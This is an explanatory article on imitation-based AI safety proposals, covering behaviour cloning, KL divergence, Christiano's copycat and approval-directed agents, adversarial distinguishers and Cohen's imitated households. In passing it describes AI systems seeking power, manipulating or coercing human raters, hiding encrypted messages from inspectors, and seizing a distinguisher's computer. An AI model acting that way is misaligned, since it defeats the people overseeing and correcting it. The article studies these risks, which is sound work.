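# Proposals to make AI safe by imitating people, and how they relate to language models as simulators

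## Imitation, reward and the kinds of AI discussed before language models

Imitation-based approaches to AI safety aim to make a powerful AI system safe by having it copy what people do instead of giving it a goal to pursue. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how capable AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, developed most of these proposals in the 2010s, before large language models became widespread. In the simplest version, the system predicts what its user would do next and does that. Other versions run many imitations of people at once, copy a person who has copies of the system as assistants, or allow a limited amount of goal-seeking in addition to the copying. Proponents hope that a system that imitates a careful, decent person will keep that person's restraint as well as their skill. Large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote,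 so a form of imitation has since become the usual first step in building an AI system.

### Copying a driver and scoring a drive

Suppose a woman drives to the same office every morning. A camera records the road ahead and a sensor records how she turns the wheel, so each moment's data pairs a situation with an action. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. She has never written this rule down and probably couldn't. She is the *demonstrator*, the person or process whose actions the system copies. The *imitator* is the system that engineers train to act as she would.

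*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to train an imitator. Engineers use ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of situations and actions, adjusting the imitator until it gives a high probability to what the person did in each situation. In the usual form, which *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) credits to work by Pomerleau in 1991, training minimizes the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator gives to the recorded action a in situation s.

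An engineer could instead write down a score, such as minutes saved minus a penalty for collisions, and have the car choose whichever turn of the wheel it expects to score best. This is maximization, even if the score is a human rater's approval instead of minutes. The difference between the two designs matters more as the systems improve, because a better imitator only gets closer to the commuter, while a better maximizer may move further from anything a driver has ever done. For example, it may drive along an empty pavement if nobody thought to penalize that.

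Early safety writers worried about systems that search very hard for high-scoring actions. Designers always leave something out of a score, and the harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find a high-scoring action that exploits the omission. These writers also argued that nearly any score is easier to raise with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. A strong maximizer would have a reason to seek those things even if its designers had asked for something harmless. Imitation appeals mainly because a system that imitates a person has no such reason unless that person has one.

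### Next-token training is behaviour cloning

Developers train a base model, the raw form of a language model, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain why this is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of the action is to add that token to the end of the text. Training then maximizes the sum, over every position in every document, of log π(next token | text so far), which is the formula from the commuter example with different symbols.

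A language model's demonstrators are the millions of people who wrote its training data. The model approximates a blend of their policies, giving the probability of each next token by taking into account everyone who might have written the words so far. The opening words narrow down the likely writers, so the model continues a page that starts like a chemistry textbook the way chemists write. The writers also knew things they didn't write down, such as what the experiment in front of them had just done, and the model can only guess at these. This describes base models, which developers usually go on to train with rewards, and that training reintroduces maximization.

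### Two directions of KL divergence

Judging a copy takes some measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P for the demonstrator's probabilities in some situation and Q for the imitator's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

with the sum running over the possible actions a. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and a base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree exactly and positive otherwise. Swapping the two gives KL(Q‖P), in general a different number, because the average now runs over the actions the imitator takes and no longer over those the demonstrator takes. KL(P‖Q) is the forward direction here and KL(Q‖P) the reverse.

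Suppose the commuter comes to a fork and can only go left or right.

| Demonstrator (left / right) | Imitator (left / right) | Forward, KL(P‖Q) | Reverse, KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 99% / 1% | 0.144 nats | 0.071 nats |
| 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.105 nats |
| 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 0.010 nats | infinite |

If the person being imitated sometimes turns right and the imitator never does, the forward divergence is infinite and the reverse divergence is small. If she never turns right, perhaps because that road ends in a quarry, and the imitator does so one time in a hundred, the forward divergence barely increases but the reverse divergence is infinite.

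Next-token training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q). The average of −log Q over the demonstrator's actions equals KL(P‖Q) plus the demonstrator's own randomness, which training can't change. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give this identity for behaviour cloning in general. The loss therefore penalizes a model heavily for missing things that people write, but only lightly for adding things that people would never write. This is the less reassuring direction for safety, because a rare and disastrous action that no demonstrator would take adds very little to the loss.

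The forward direction also pushes an imitator that is too simple for its demonstrator to cover everything the demonstrator does, whereas the reverse direction tends to make it copy one habit well. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) found in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that behaviour cloning often blends two distinct ways of acting into one that the demonstrator never used. At the fork, a cloned policy that can output only one steering angle may average left and right and hit the tree in the middle. A language model can at least give each branch its own probability.

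Ghasemipour and colleagues examined why behaviour cloning had done much worse than some rival methods on simulated robots when demonstrations were few. The rivals used other divergences, and they trained the imitator to end up in the same situations as the demonstrator as well as to act the same way once there. Most of the rivals' advantage came from matching situations rather than from the direction of the divergence.

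### Compounding error

Behaviour cloning trains only on situations that the demonstrator got into, but the imitator's own actions affect what it sees next. If an imitator trained on a commuter's driving drifts a little towards the kerb, it sees a view that is missing from its training data because the commuter never drifted, and its next action is more likely to be wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way and gave a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the length of the task.

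Let e be the chance per step that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice, measured in situations that the demonstrator's own driving produces. If the drive lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, the imitator's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²e. With e = 0.0001 and T = 100, the chance of at least one slip is about 1 in 100. In the worst case the imitator never recovers and every later step goes wrong too, which makes about 50 bad steps on average, since a slip may come early or late. The average extra cost is then about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is within the bound of 100² × 0.0001 = 1. If a slip spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be Te = 0.01. Making the drive ten times longer at the same e raises the bound from 1 to 100.

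The quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a model is given the correct previous output during training but must later rely on its own outputs. With the same e and T, the paper's formula for this example gives about 0.50 expected mistakes, fifty times as many as if the mistakes were independent.

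Their remedy is to have the demonstrator correct the learner in situations that the learner reaches by itself. The algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The imitator then drives, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the engineers add those labels to the old data and retrain on all of it. They repeat this many times. Ross and colleagues proved that any policy with error rate e in the situations it creates itself has an extra cost of at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can steer back from the kerb at once, u is about 1 and the bound is 0.01. If the wrong action sends the car into the quarry, u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 1, so the guarantee is no better than it was without the corrections.

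DAgger reaches this bound only up to a constant, and the proof relies on idealized assumptions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bounds don't guarantee performance with finite data. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can be asked at any time what to do in any situation, so recorded demonstrations alone aren't enough.

Where such a demonstrator exists, the practical gain can be large. In a robot retrieval task, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports 66.7% success after training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, and 87.8% after training on the same number of labels from situations the student had reached. Plain cloning with 111,555 labels reached 78.8%, so the kind of situation mattered more than the amount of data. The gain is smaller for language-model agents. In *Revisiting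 DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model label the turns of small models that were fixing software bugs. The small models then solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of real bugs, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best of the other training methods tested.

### When cloning escapes the quadratic cost

For over a decade the usual lesson was that pure cloning pays a quadratic price and interactive correction a linear one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this gap came from the way earlier work had analysed cloning. The earlier analysis counted wrong actions. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in total reward is at most

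8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the task enters only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If a single reward of at most 1 comes at the end, it doesn't grow at all.

The proof uses the probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at any point in a drive. Until they first disagree, both have seen exactly the same situations, so this probability is the same on the demonstrator's recorded drives as when the imitator drives. The older bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues showed that the number of recorded drives needed to push the chance of any disagreement below, say, 1% need not rise with the length of the drive.

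Their result has three conditions:

- The true demonstrator must be among the policies the learner considers, an assumption known as realizability.
- One set of parameters must serve every step, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation.

When the demonstrator's choices involve chance and there are rewards at every step, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of a run's length. No learner can avoid this in general, even one that can ask for corrections.

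Language models share parameters across steps, but people don't always write the same next word after the same text. This randomness does less harm if all that matters is one bounded score for the finished text, such as whether a proof is correct. Under realizability, the model's shortfall on that score still doesn't grow with the length of the text, though the model improves more slowly with data. Realizability is the less plausible condition, because it requires some setting of the model's parameters to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, proved that without it the error can again grow with length. In their examples, some available model is close to the demonstrator, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance from the demonstrator is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They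 also proved that no objective that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this in general. Other methods can in principle, but the one they describe is impractical to compute.

Foster and colleagues had also concluded that, under their conditions, corrections bring no general advantage over plain recordings. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that this conclusion depends on counting data in whole runs. If the demonstrator instead labels single situations, and each label costs C times as much as a recorded one, correction has the better guarantee whenever C is well below R/u. For a 100-step drive with easily fixed mistakes, R/u is 100, so correction keeps the better guarantee even if its labels cost several times as much as recorded ones. On several simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

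Imitation errors can grow faster in robotics than in text generation. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are quantities like a steering angle, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down when left alone. In one simulation, doing nothing ended up better than every policy they trained. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth. With discrete actions, such as choosing tokens, the error grows at most polynomially.

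### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The safety debate of the early 2010s mostly sorted AI systems by what they would do for people, not by how they would be trained. The best-known list is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. A *tool* is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, records Bostrom's view that any of these could more or less emulate the others, and that which of them is safer is less obvious than it looks. It also quotes an older objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, to the idea that an oracle could do without goals. He argued that to find good answers among all the possible ones,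 an oracle must already search powerfully and decide what to think about. An imitator fits the list awkwardly, because whether it answers, obeys or acts on its own depends on what its demonstrator would have done.

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is not an agent, a genie or an oracle, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in *janus simulators*. Janus proposed another kind of AI, the *simulator*, which is a model trained to predict data. A user can run it forward to generate many different characters and processes.

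## Predicting the user and doing the same: Christiano's arguments for and against

Seven years before janus wrote about simulators, Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI, examined the simplest form of imitation. In *Against mimicry* he described a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does the same. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears, but still seriously flawed. He probably wrote the post around September 2015. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists it just before a companion piece, which Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) date to 19 September 2015 in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

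### The copycat

Copying is hard to define when the person and the machine have different bodies. A user with two hands can't show what she would do in the situation of a robot with one gripper on a rail. Christiano suggested imagining that she operates the robot by remote control, for her own purposes, so that her commands have the same format as the robot's outputs. The system predicts her commands as well as it can from its own sensor readings. She may see or remember things that the sensors miss, which adds to the uncertainty in its predictions.

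The user may also be bad at the job. In 2015, control systems could already make robots do things that a human operator would find very hard, and Christiano expected that gap to widen. He proposed copying a person who has an AI system to help her, an idea that later developed into amplification. One system might handle basic motions such as gripping and lifting. The user would combine these motions to do a complicated task, and another system would learn from her how to combine them.

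Some people also object that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problems she is working on. Christiano replied that a predictor can use any technique that helps. If the user makes sensible plans, a planning algorithm will help predict which plan she follows. A copycat of a chess player could well contain a chess engine, along with something that estimates which of the engine's good moves the player would overlook.

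Christiano's short argument for the copycat's safety is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Nobody has to define a good outcome or list all the bad ones. But the argument depends on a perfect copy, and Christiano doubted that anyone would get one. A machine that beats people at many things may still be quite unable to match them at others, and he expected most realistic systems to fall short of an exact match in any rich domain.

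### A robot that does best by failing

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in a way that looks nearly the same as her failures. Anyone training it would want it to stack the blocks slowly, but Christiano argued that, for many natural definitions of "best", the best copy of her is a robot that fails every time.

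His claim is easy to check. Each attempt ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. Her probabilities for these results are 0.95, 0 and 0.05, and the robot's are 0, 1 − w and w, where w is the probability that it fails. If we count the robot's collapses as identical to hers, a collapse is the only result they can share, so the chance that they do the same thing on one attempt each is 0.05 × w. This is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails (w = 1). If the robot fails only as often as she does (w = 0.05) and otherwise stacks slowly, the chance is 1 in 400.

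The reverse KL divergence, KL(robot‖human), is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. It is finite only at w = 1, where it equals ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so minimizing it produces the robot that always fails. The forward divergence, KL(human‖robot), can't rank the robot's options because it is infinite for every w, since the human usually stacks fast and the robot never does.

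Christiano also claimed that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it always fails, but this depends on the measure. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is 0.95 for every w of at least 0.05. An observer who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses as well as possible whose it was will be right with probability (1 + distance)/2. This is 97.5% whether the robot always fails or fails only as often as the person does.

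Jensen–Shannon divergence breaks this tie. It is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an even mixture of the two, and it ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Unlike total variation, it accounts for how confident the observer can be in each guess. In the blocks example it falls steadily as w rises, so it slightly favours failure.

| Measure | Robot fails 5% of the time (w = 0.05) | Robot always fails (w = 1) | Favours |
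|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same thing | 0.25% | 5% | Always failing |
| Reverse KL(robot‖human) | infinite | 3.0 nats | Always failing |
| Forward KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite | Neither |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.658 nats | 0.593 nats | Always failing |

So Christiano was right about the chance of a match, about one direction of the KL divergence, and about one reasonable measure of how hard the two are to tell apart. He was too quick about the direction of KL that language-model training uses, and about an observer who only counts correct guesses. Still, the robot that people would want doesn't score best on any of the five measures.

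Discarding the failed demonstrations doesn't help. The person then always stacks fast and the robot never does, so every measure in the table gives the worst possible score to anything the robot can do. Ignoring speed does help here, because if a slow stack counts as the same result as a fast one, the robot with w = 0.05 is a perfect copy. But then somebody has to decide which differences matter, and if only the finished pile counts, a robot that shoved the person's hand out of the way would also be acceptable. Christiano saw no easy and principled fix. Taylor and colleagues later listed the general version as an open problem, which is to find a measurable objective on which a system's score improves as it gets better at imitating a human.

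Christiano concluded that engineers can train a system to imitate a person, but they get no guarantee that it won't do anything the person wouldn't. He also concluded that they shouldn't want this guarantee, because it would rule out stacking blocks slowly, which this person never does.

### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, answered in the 2019 discussion of his post *Just Imitate Humans?* that he didn't see why a good approximation of optimal sequence prediction would go wrong. In the ideal version, the system starts with many hypotheses about how the person acts. After each action it sees, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of the hypothesis that she always drops the blocks falls to zero after her first success. After a few hundred attempts, nearly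 all the weight is on hypotheses in which she stacks fast about 95% of the time, and the imitator acts on those.

Cohen granted that an imitator with too little data, or with a bad approximation of ideal prediction, could fail as the robot does. But he expected it to learn every human ability that it is able to learn. He was impatient with the complaint that we really want the robot just to solve the task, and called it a wish for safe AGI, a machine with general intelligence that is already safe. A more capable option than imitation would of course be better if someone could show that it was safe.

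This is a good reply if the robot is slow because it hasn't learned enough yet, but it doesn't help if the robot can't stack fast however much data it gets. Cohen described his objective as minimizing the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitation. This is the forward direction, and for the blocks robot it is infinite whatever the robot does. Real learners rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the robot manages a fast stack once in a thousand attempts and can't improve on that. The forward divergence is then finite, at about 6.51 nats if the robot fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, and about 6.36 nats if it fails in all 999 of the other attempts. Failing more often lowers the divergence because the person's stacks sometimes collapse, while stacking slowly doesn't lower it because she never stacks slowly. Christiano's claim about KL therefore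 holds in both directions once the forward divergence is finite.

The two of them largely agree about the example but disagree about how often real systems are in the robot's position. A language model has an advantage over the robot because it can output any token that a person can type, but it may not be able to match the thinking behind the tokens. For example, a mathematician might write a correct proof 95% of the time and a flawed one the rest of the time, and never write "I can't do this". A model that can't follow the mathematics gets a lower training loss by writing something like her flawed proofs than by admitting that it is stuck. Like the slow stack, the admission is something a user would prefer but the demonstrator never does.

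### Approval-directed agents

Christiano concluded that falling back on maximization was sensible, and the only response anyone really understood at the time. Engineers could maximize over outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers from a person's behaviour what reward she seems to be pursuing and then pursues it. Or they could maximize over single actions, using a rater's score.

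Christiano had already worked out a proposal of the second sort, the approval-directed agent. In his posts, the human overseer is Hugh and the AI system is Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the blocks example, Arthur correctly stacks the blocks slowly, because Hugh would rate a slow stack far above a collapse, even though he would have stacked them faster himself.

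An approval-directed agent still differs from one that maximizes outcomes. In chess, an outcome maximizer plays the move most likely to win. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would judge best after careful thought, which may be a worse move if Hugh is a weak player. In exchange, Arthur defers to Hugh. *Abstract approval-direction* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it can from it. A system whose goal is to satisfy the user's values might gain from the extra information. An approval-directed system only has to predict whether the user would approve of the operation, which is not difficult. For the same reason, it should follow instructions even when it has what seems like a better idea.

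Hugh has to be careful with the scale of his ratings, because Arthur is often unsure what rating Hugh will give. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing drops to about −9 and Arthur stops.

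A bigger worry is that Arthur looks for the action with the highest rating, which may not be a good action. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) uses the example of a system that writes stories for a human judge. A system much smarter than the judge might manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a bad story a high score. A less capable one might plagiarize, since copying a story is easier than detecting the copying. Taylor and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a system draws pictures of cats and hides an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of the image. Those bits would look random anyway, so an inspector without the key has no effective way to find the message, even if the inspector is more intelligent than the system.

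An imitator has no incentive to fool the people rating it, but it may not copy well enough to be useful. An approval-directed agent can be useful without copying how people work, but it searches for whatever scores well. A commenter who was evidently Christiano compared the two in a comment on *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a LessWrong post. He thought that imitation avoids the usual safety concerns altogether, whereas approval-direction has "extremely diluted" versions of them. He was still more optimistic about approval-direction, because training a system to imitate a human may be harder than training it to do the task. Taylor and colleagues had the same doubt about difficult work. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be much harder than training a system to do engineering.

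### Adversarial imitation

One way to avoid choosing a measure of similarity by hand is to train a second system to find the differences, as in the generative adversarial networks that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. If the task is to generate pictures, one network, the imitator, produces them, and another, the distinguisher, learns to tell them from real ones. The imitator learns to produce pictures that the distinguisher labels as real. Each improvement in one network gives the other something new to learn. If the distinguisher were perfect at every stage, the imitator in the original formulation would be minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a blocks robot trained this way would still drift towards failure.

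A separate problem is that real distinguishers are imperfect. MIRI asks whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much. A weaker distinguisher would miss subtle changes to a picture, even very inhuman ones. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that answers questions in the style of a particular person. If the distinguisher understands grammar but not content, training will only make the answers grammatical.

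*The AI That Pretends To Be Human* proposes to deal with this by brute force, using two AI systems. One produces a solution that is more likely than not to satisfy a human judge, and also tries to pass as human. The other, the distinguisher, has much more computing power and tries to tell the first system's output from a human's. A commenter objected that hiding an encrypted message is so much easier than detecting one that the distinguisher would need exponentially more computing power. The post's author thought this scenario very unlikely, because the AI would need to output large files such as images and to know that somebody meant to decode them. The objection still seems right about what a distinguisher can guarantee. Christiano, if it was he, also pointed out that the separate aim of solving the problem is redundant, because the distinguisher compares the system's output with successful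 human solutions and could already tell an unsuccessful one apart.

### Meeting halfway

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* is Christiano's attempt to fix direct imitation. He thought that asking for approval suits systems too weak to fool the user, and that mimicry suits systems powerful enough to imitate the user. But a real system may be strong in some respects and weak in others, so it might be able to manipulate the user but not imitate them. Christiano proposed that the user change how they do the task to make it easier to copy.

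He set this up as a game with a third player, an AI distinguisher called Eva. In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva tries to classify the outputs as Hugh's or Arthur's. Arthur trains only to make Eva attribute its output to Hugh, and isn't told what the task is. Hugh must complete the task every time, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.

When stacking blocks, Hugh would soon find that Eva recognizes him by his speed, so he would slow down to 10 seconds. Arthur could then pass for Hugh by stacking slowly too, but a collapse would expose Arthur at once, because Hugh never lets the pile fall.

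The game can get stuck in three ways. Eva may be unable to tell the players apart, Hugh may be unable to do the task in a way that looks like Arthur's, or Arthur may be unable to imitate Hugh. Christiano used this to work out what Arthur can learn. Suppose Arthur is failing at some task X. Hugh always succeeds, and we assume Eva can recognize success, so Eva can tell them apart. Eva thereby divides the possible ways of achieving X into those it would attribute to Hugh and those it would attribute to Arthur. If Hugh could find a method Eva would attribute to Arthur, he would switch to it, and if Arthur could find one Eva would attribute to Hugh, training would lead Arthur to use it.

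Christiano therefore said that Arthur can learn whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can achieve. By his definition, the intersection can achieve X unless Eva can learn to sort every method for X into two groups, H and A, such that Hugh could not master any method in A and Arthur could not master any method in H.

This requires more than both being able to do X. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur can move only by crawling, Eva puts walking in H and crawling in A, and the intersection can't move at all. Christiano accepted that the intersection might be much weaker than either of them. He hoped to make up for this by bootstrapping, with Hugh using AI assistants to extend what he can do, but he wasn't sure how often that would work.

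Another of his posts, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, shows that a method published by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004 already had nearly the same structure. Their algorithm finds a scoring rule that separates an expert's behaviour from all the learner's attempts so far, trains the learner to do well on that rule, and repeats, but the expert never adapts. Christiano imagined a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The algorithm may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Under Christiano's scheme, the human would look at the rule, stop collecting stars, keep playing for points, and let the algorithm find a new rule.

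In a simple game, Hugh could read the rule from a list of coefficients. In general, he needs another way to understand what Eva has learned, such as detailed feedback, a transparent model or explanations from Eva. Even then, he may struggle to behave like a machine, so he might need AI help with that too. For example, he could choose where a character in the game should move and let an AI system handle the movement, which would make his play look less distinctively human.

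Playing a full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time. In Christiano's version for everyday use, Arthur proposes an action x, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because something looks wrong, the system pauses before carrying out x. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x and can question Eva about how it will judge. He then produces his own action x′, which should both do what he wants and pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. Eva receives 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur receives the opposite. Arthur always chooses x to maximize its expected payoff in the current round, assuming the check will take place.

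These payoffs reward Arthur for failing at the blocks if Hugh makes no effort to adapt. When Hugh stacks in his usual way, Eva can be wrong only if both of them fail and it has to guess at random. Arthur's expected payoff is then 0.05w − 1, which is −0.95 if Arthur always fails and −1 if it always stacks slowly. If Hugh instead stacks slowly every time, that change alone raises Arthur's expected payoff for a slow stack from −1 to 0, because Eva has to guess, while a collapse gets −1.

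Christiano's argument for safety was that nothing in the scheme optimizes for consequences in the outside world, because Arthur's payoff depends only on Eva's guess. Hugh is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so Arthur would expose himself by proposing one, provided Eva is intelligent enough to recognize it. The system can also refuse any action that Eva thinks probably came from Arthur.

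Cohen thought that this looked more like "the worst of both worlds", or at least no better than imitation. He was partly right about ability, since the intersection can do nothing that Hugh couldn't do himself, and sometimes much less. But the scheme does better than plain imitation in the blocks example, and it should do so wherever Hugh can adapt easily. Cohen also objected that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world to shut Eva down. He later corrected this, saying that in current adversarial networks the distinguisher affects the imitator only through training updates, and the imitator doesn't model the distinguisher's verdict as depending on the state of the world. He thought that the incentive might return in other designs, though he wasn't sure. Christiano's payoff rule gives some protection, because Eva judges x before anyone carries it out and Arthur's payoff covers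 only that round, so seizing Eva's computer would come too late to help. But x itself could still contain something that corrupts Eva's judgment as Eva reads it.

### How developers trained assistants

The developers of language-model assistants ended up using the copycat, followed by something close to approval-direction. The best-known early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper that Christiano co-wrote. OpenAI first trained a base model on good answers that people had written to users' requests. It then had people rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and trained the model further to produce answers that people would rank highly.

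Training on written answers is behaviour cloning with a more carefully chosen demonstrator. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that it uses the same next-token loss as before but applies it only to the answer, not the request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as standard practice across many language-model projects.

Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that learned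 from the written answers. The reward model plays the same role as Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating. But Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length, while the people paid to rank answers may have only a few minutes.

Ranking also gets around the blocks problem in a way that *Against mimicry* only hints at. Raters compare answers that the model itself produced, so they never ask for something it can't do. A rater who sees one slow stack and one collapse picks the slow stack. However, the raters Christiano mentions in *Against mimicry* would score how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, so maximizing their scores would still be a way to imitate. Raters of assistants mostly judge whether an answer is good, and they can prefer an answer because it is unlike anything a person would have written. The safety argument for the copycat doesn't cover such answers.

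Having the human, Hugh, act in ways the AI could copy did not become a standard step, and neither did using an adversary, Eva, to tell the two apart. Christiano had expected something like meeting halfway to happen informally, with researchers choosing tasks their systems could manage and ways of doing them that their systems could copy. Imitating text turned out not to need an adversary. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* expressed the hope that adversarial networks would one day write text that passes for human, and called the existing method, predicting the next character a person would type, "kind of crude". Base models use that method with tokens in place of characters.

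In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano pointed out that most machine learning was already imitation, since image recognition copied the people who labelled the images and machine translation copied human translators. He thought these methods might stop working as they scaled up, but he didn't expect them to become dangerous. If they did stop working, he thought developers would replace them or add something to them.

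## Running many imitated people instead of a superhuman optimizer

A perfect copy of a person can do only what that person can do, so it may be too weak to matter if someone else is building a machine that outthinks everyone. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether speed and numbers could make up for this. He imagined running many imitated people, much faster than humans think, and using them to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The result would be a *singleton*, meaning a single authority that can enforce its decisions worldwide, or at least global coordination backed by preventative policing. Someone would still have to convince the serious AI laboratories that running a superhuman system was unacceptably dangerous, a task Cohen called "neither trivial nor hopeless".

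### A household at a keyboard

Cohen would put a group of people in a house with a computer that shows them images, videos and audio files, and have them respond by typing. Each keystroke is an action, and everything that happens between two keystrokes is an observation. The residents take turns and can work together, and they can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. One commenter pointed out that an imitated person would soon meet situations that no demonstrator had faced, such as being able to copy itself but unable to get a hug. Cohen answered that this was why he would imitate a household. He agreed that collecting the data would take an enormous amount of time, but said people could start now.

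The learner is the ideal predictor that Cohen had in mind in his reply to Christiano, with the household's true policy among its hypotheses. Once the developers are satisfied, they keep only the most probable policy and freeze it. Running it then takes little computation, because the computer no longer has to track the other policies. Cohen cited a formal result that, with enough data, this policy's predictions get arbitrarily close to the truth, even about events far in the future. The result relies on realizability and on comparing every candidate policy, which Cohen accepted that no practical learner does. It also holds only while new observations arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

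He later extended the scheme to many households by putting an identifying number before each observation. To get a response like household 2's, an operator puts a 2 before the question. The learner can use data from every household to improve its model of each one, and the operators still choose which household it imitates. People do something similar with a base model when they start a prompt with an author's name.

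The imitated households would monitor computers and people, write code, hack, phish, earn money and manage one another. Cohen thought this flexible management might give his approach an advantage over HCH, Christiano's idealized tree of people in which each person consults further copies of the tree.

He didn't know how many copies the plan would need. He was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough, because that allows one watcher for every person then alive, though one watcher could probably handle ten people. He thought further discussion could plausibly convince him that 1,000 was enough. Even 10 might be, if they could earn enough to pay for a rapidly growing number of others.

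### Training the imitator and choosing what to copy

Cohen said little about how a real system would approximate this ideal learner. Two pages on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, address that problem more directly. One of them, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, compares adversarial training with a method it calls retrodiction. Retrodiction scores the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, as next-token training does.

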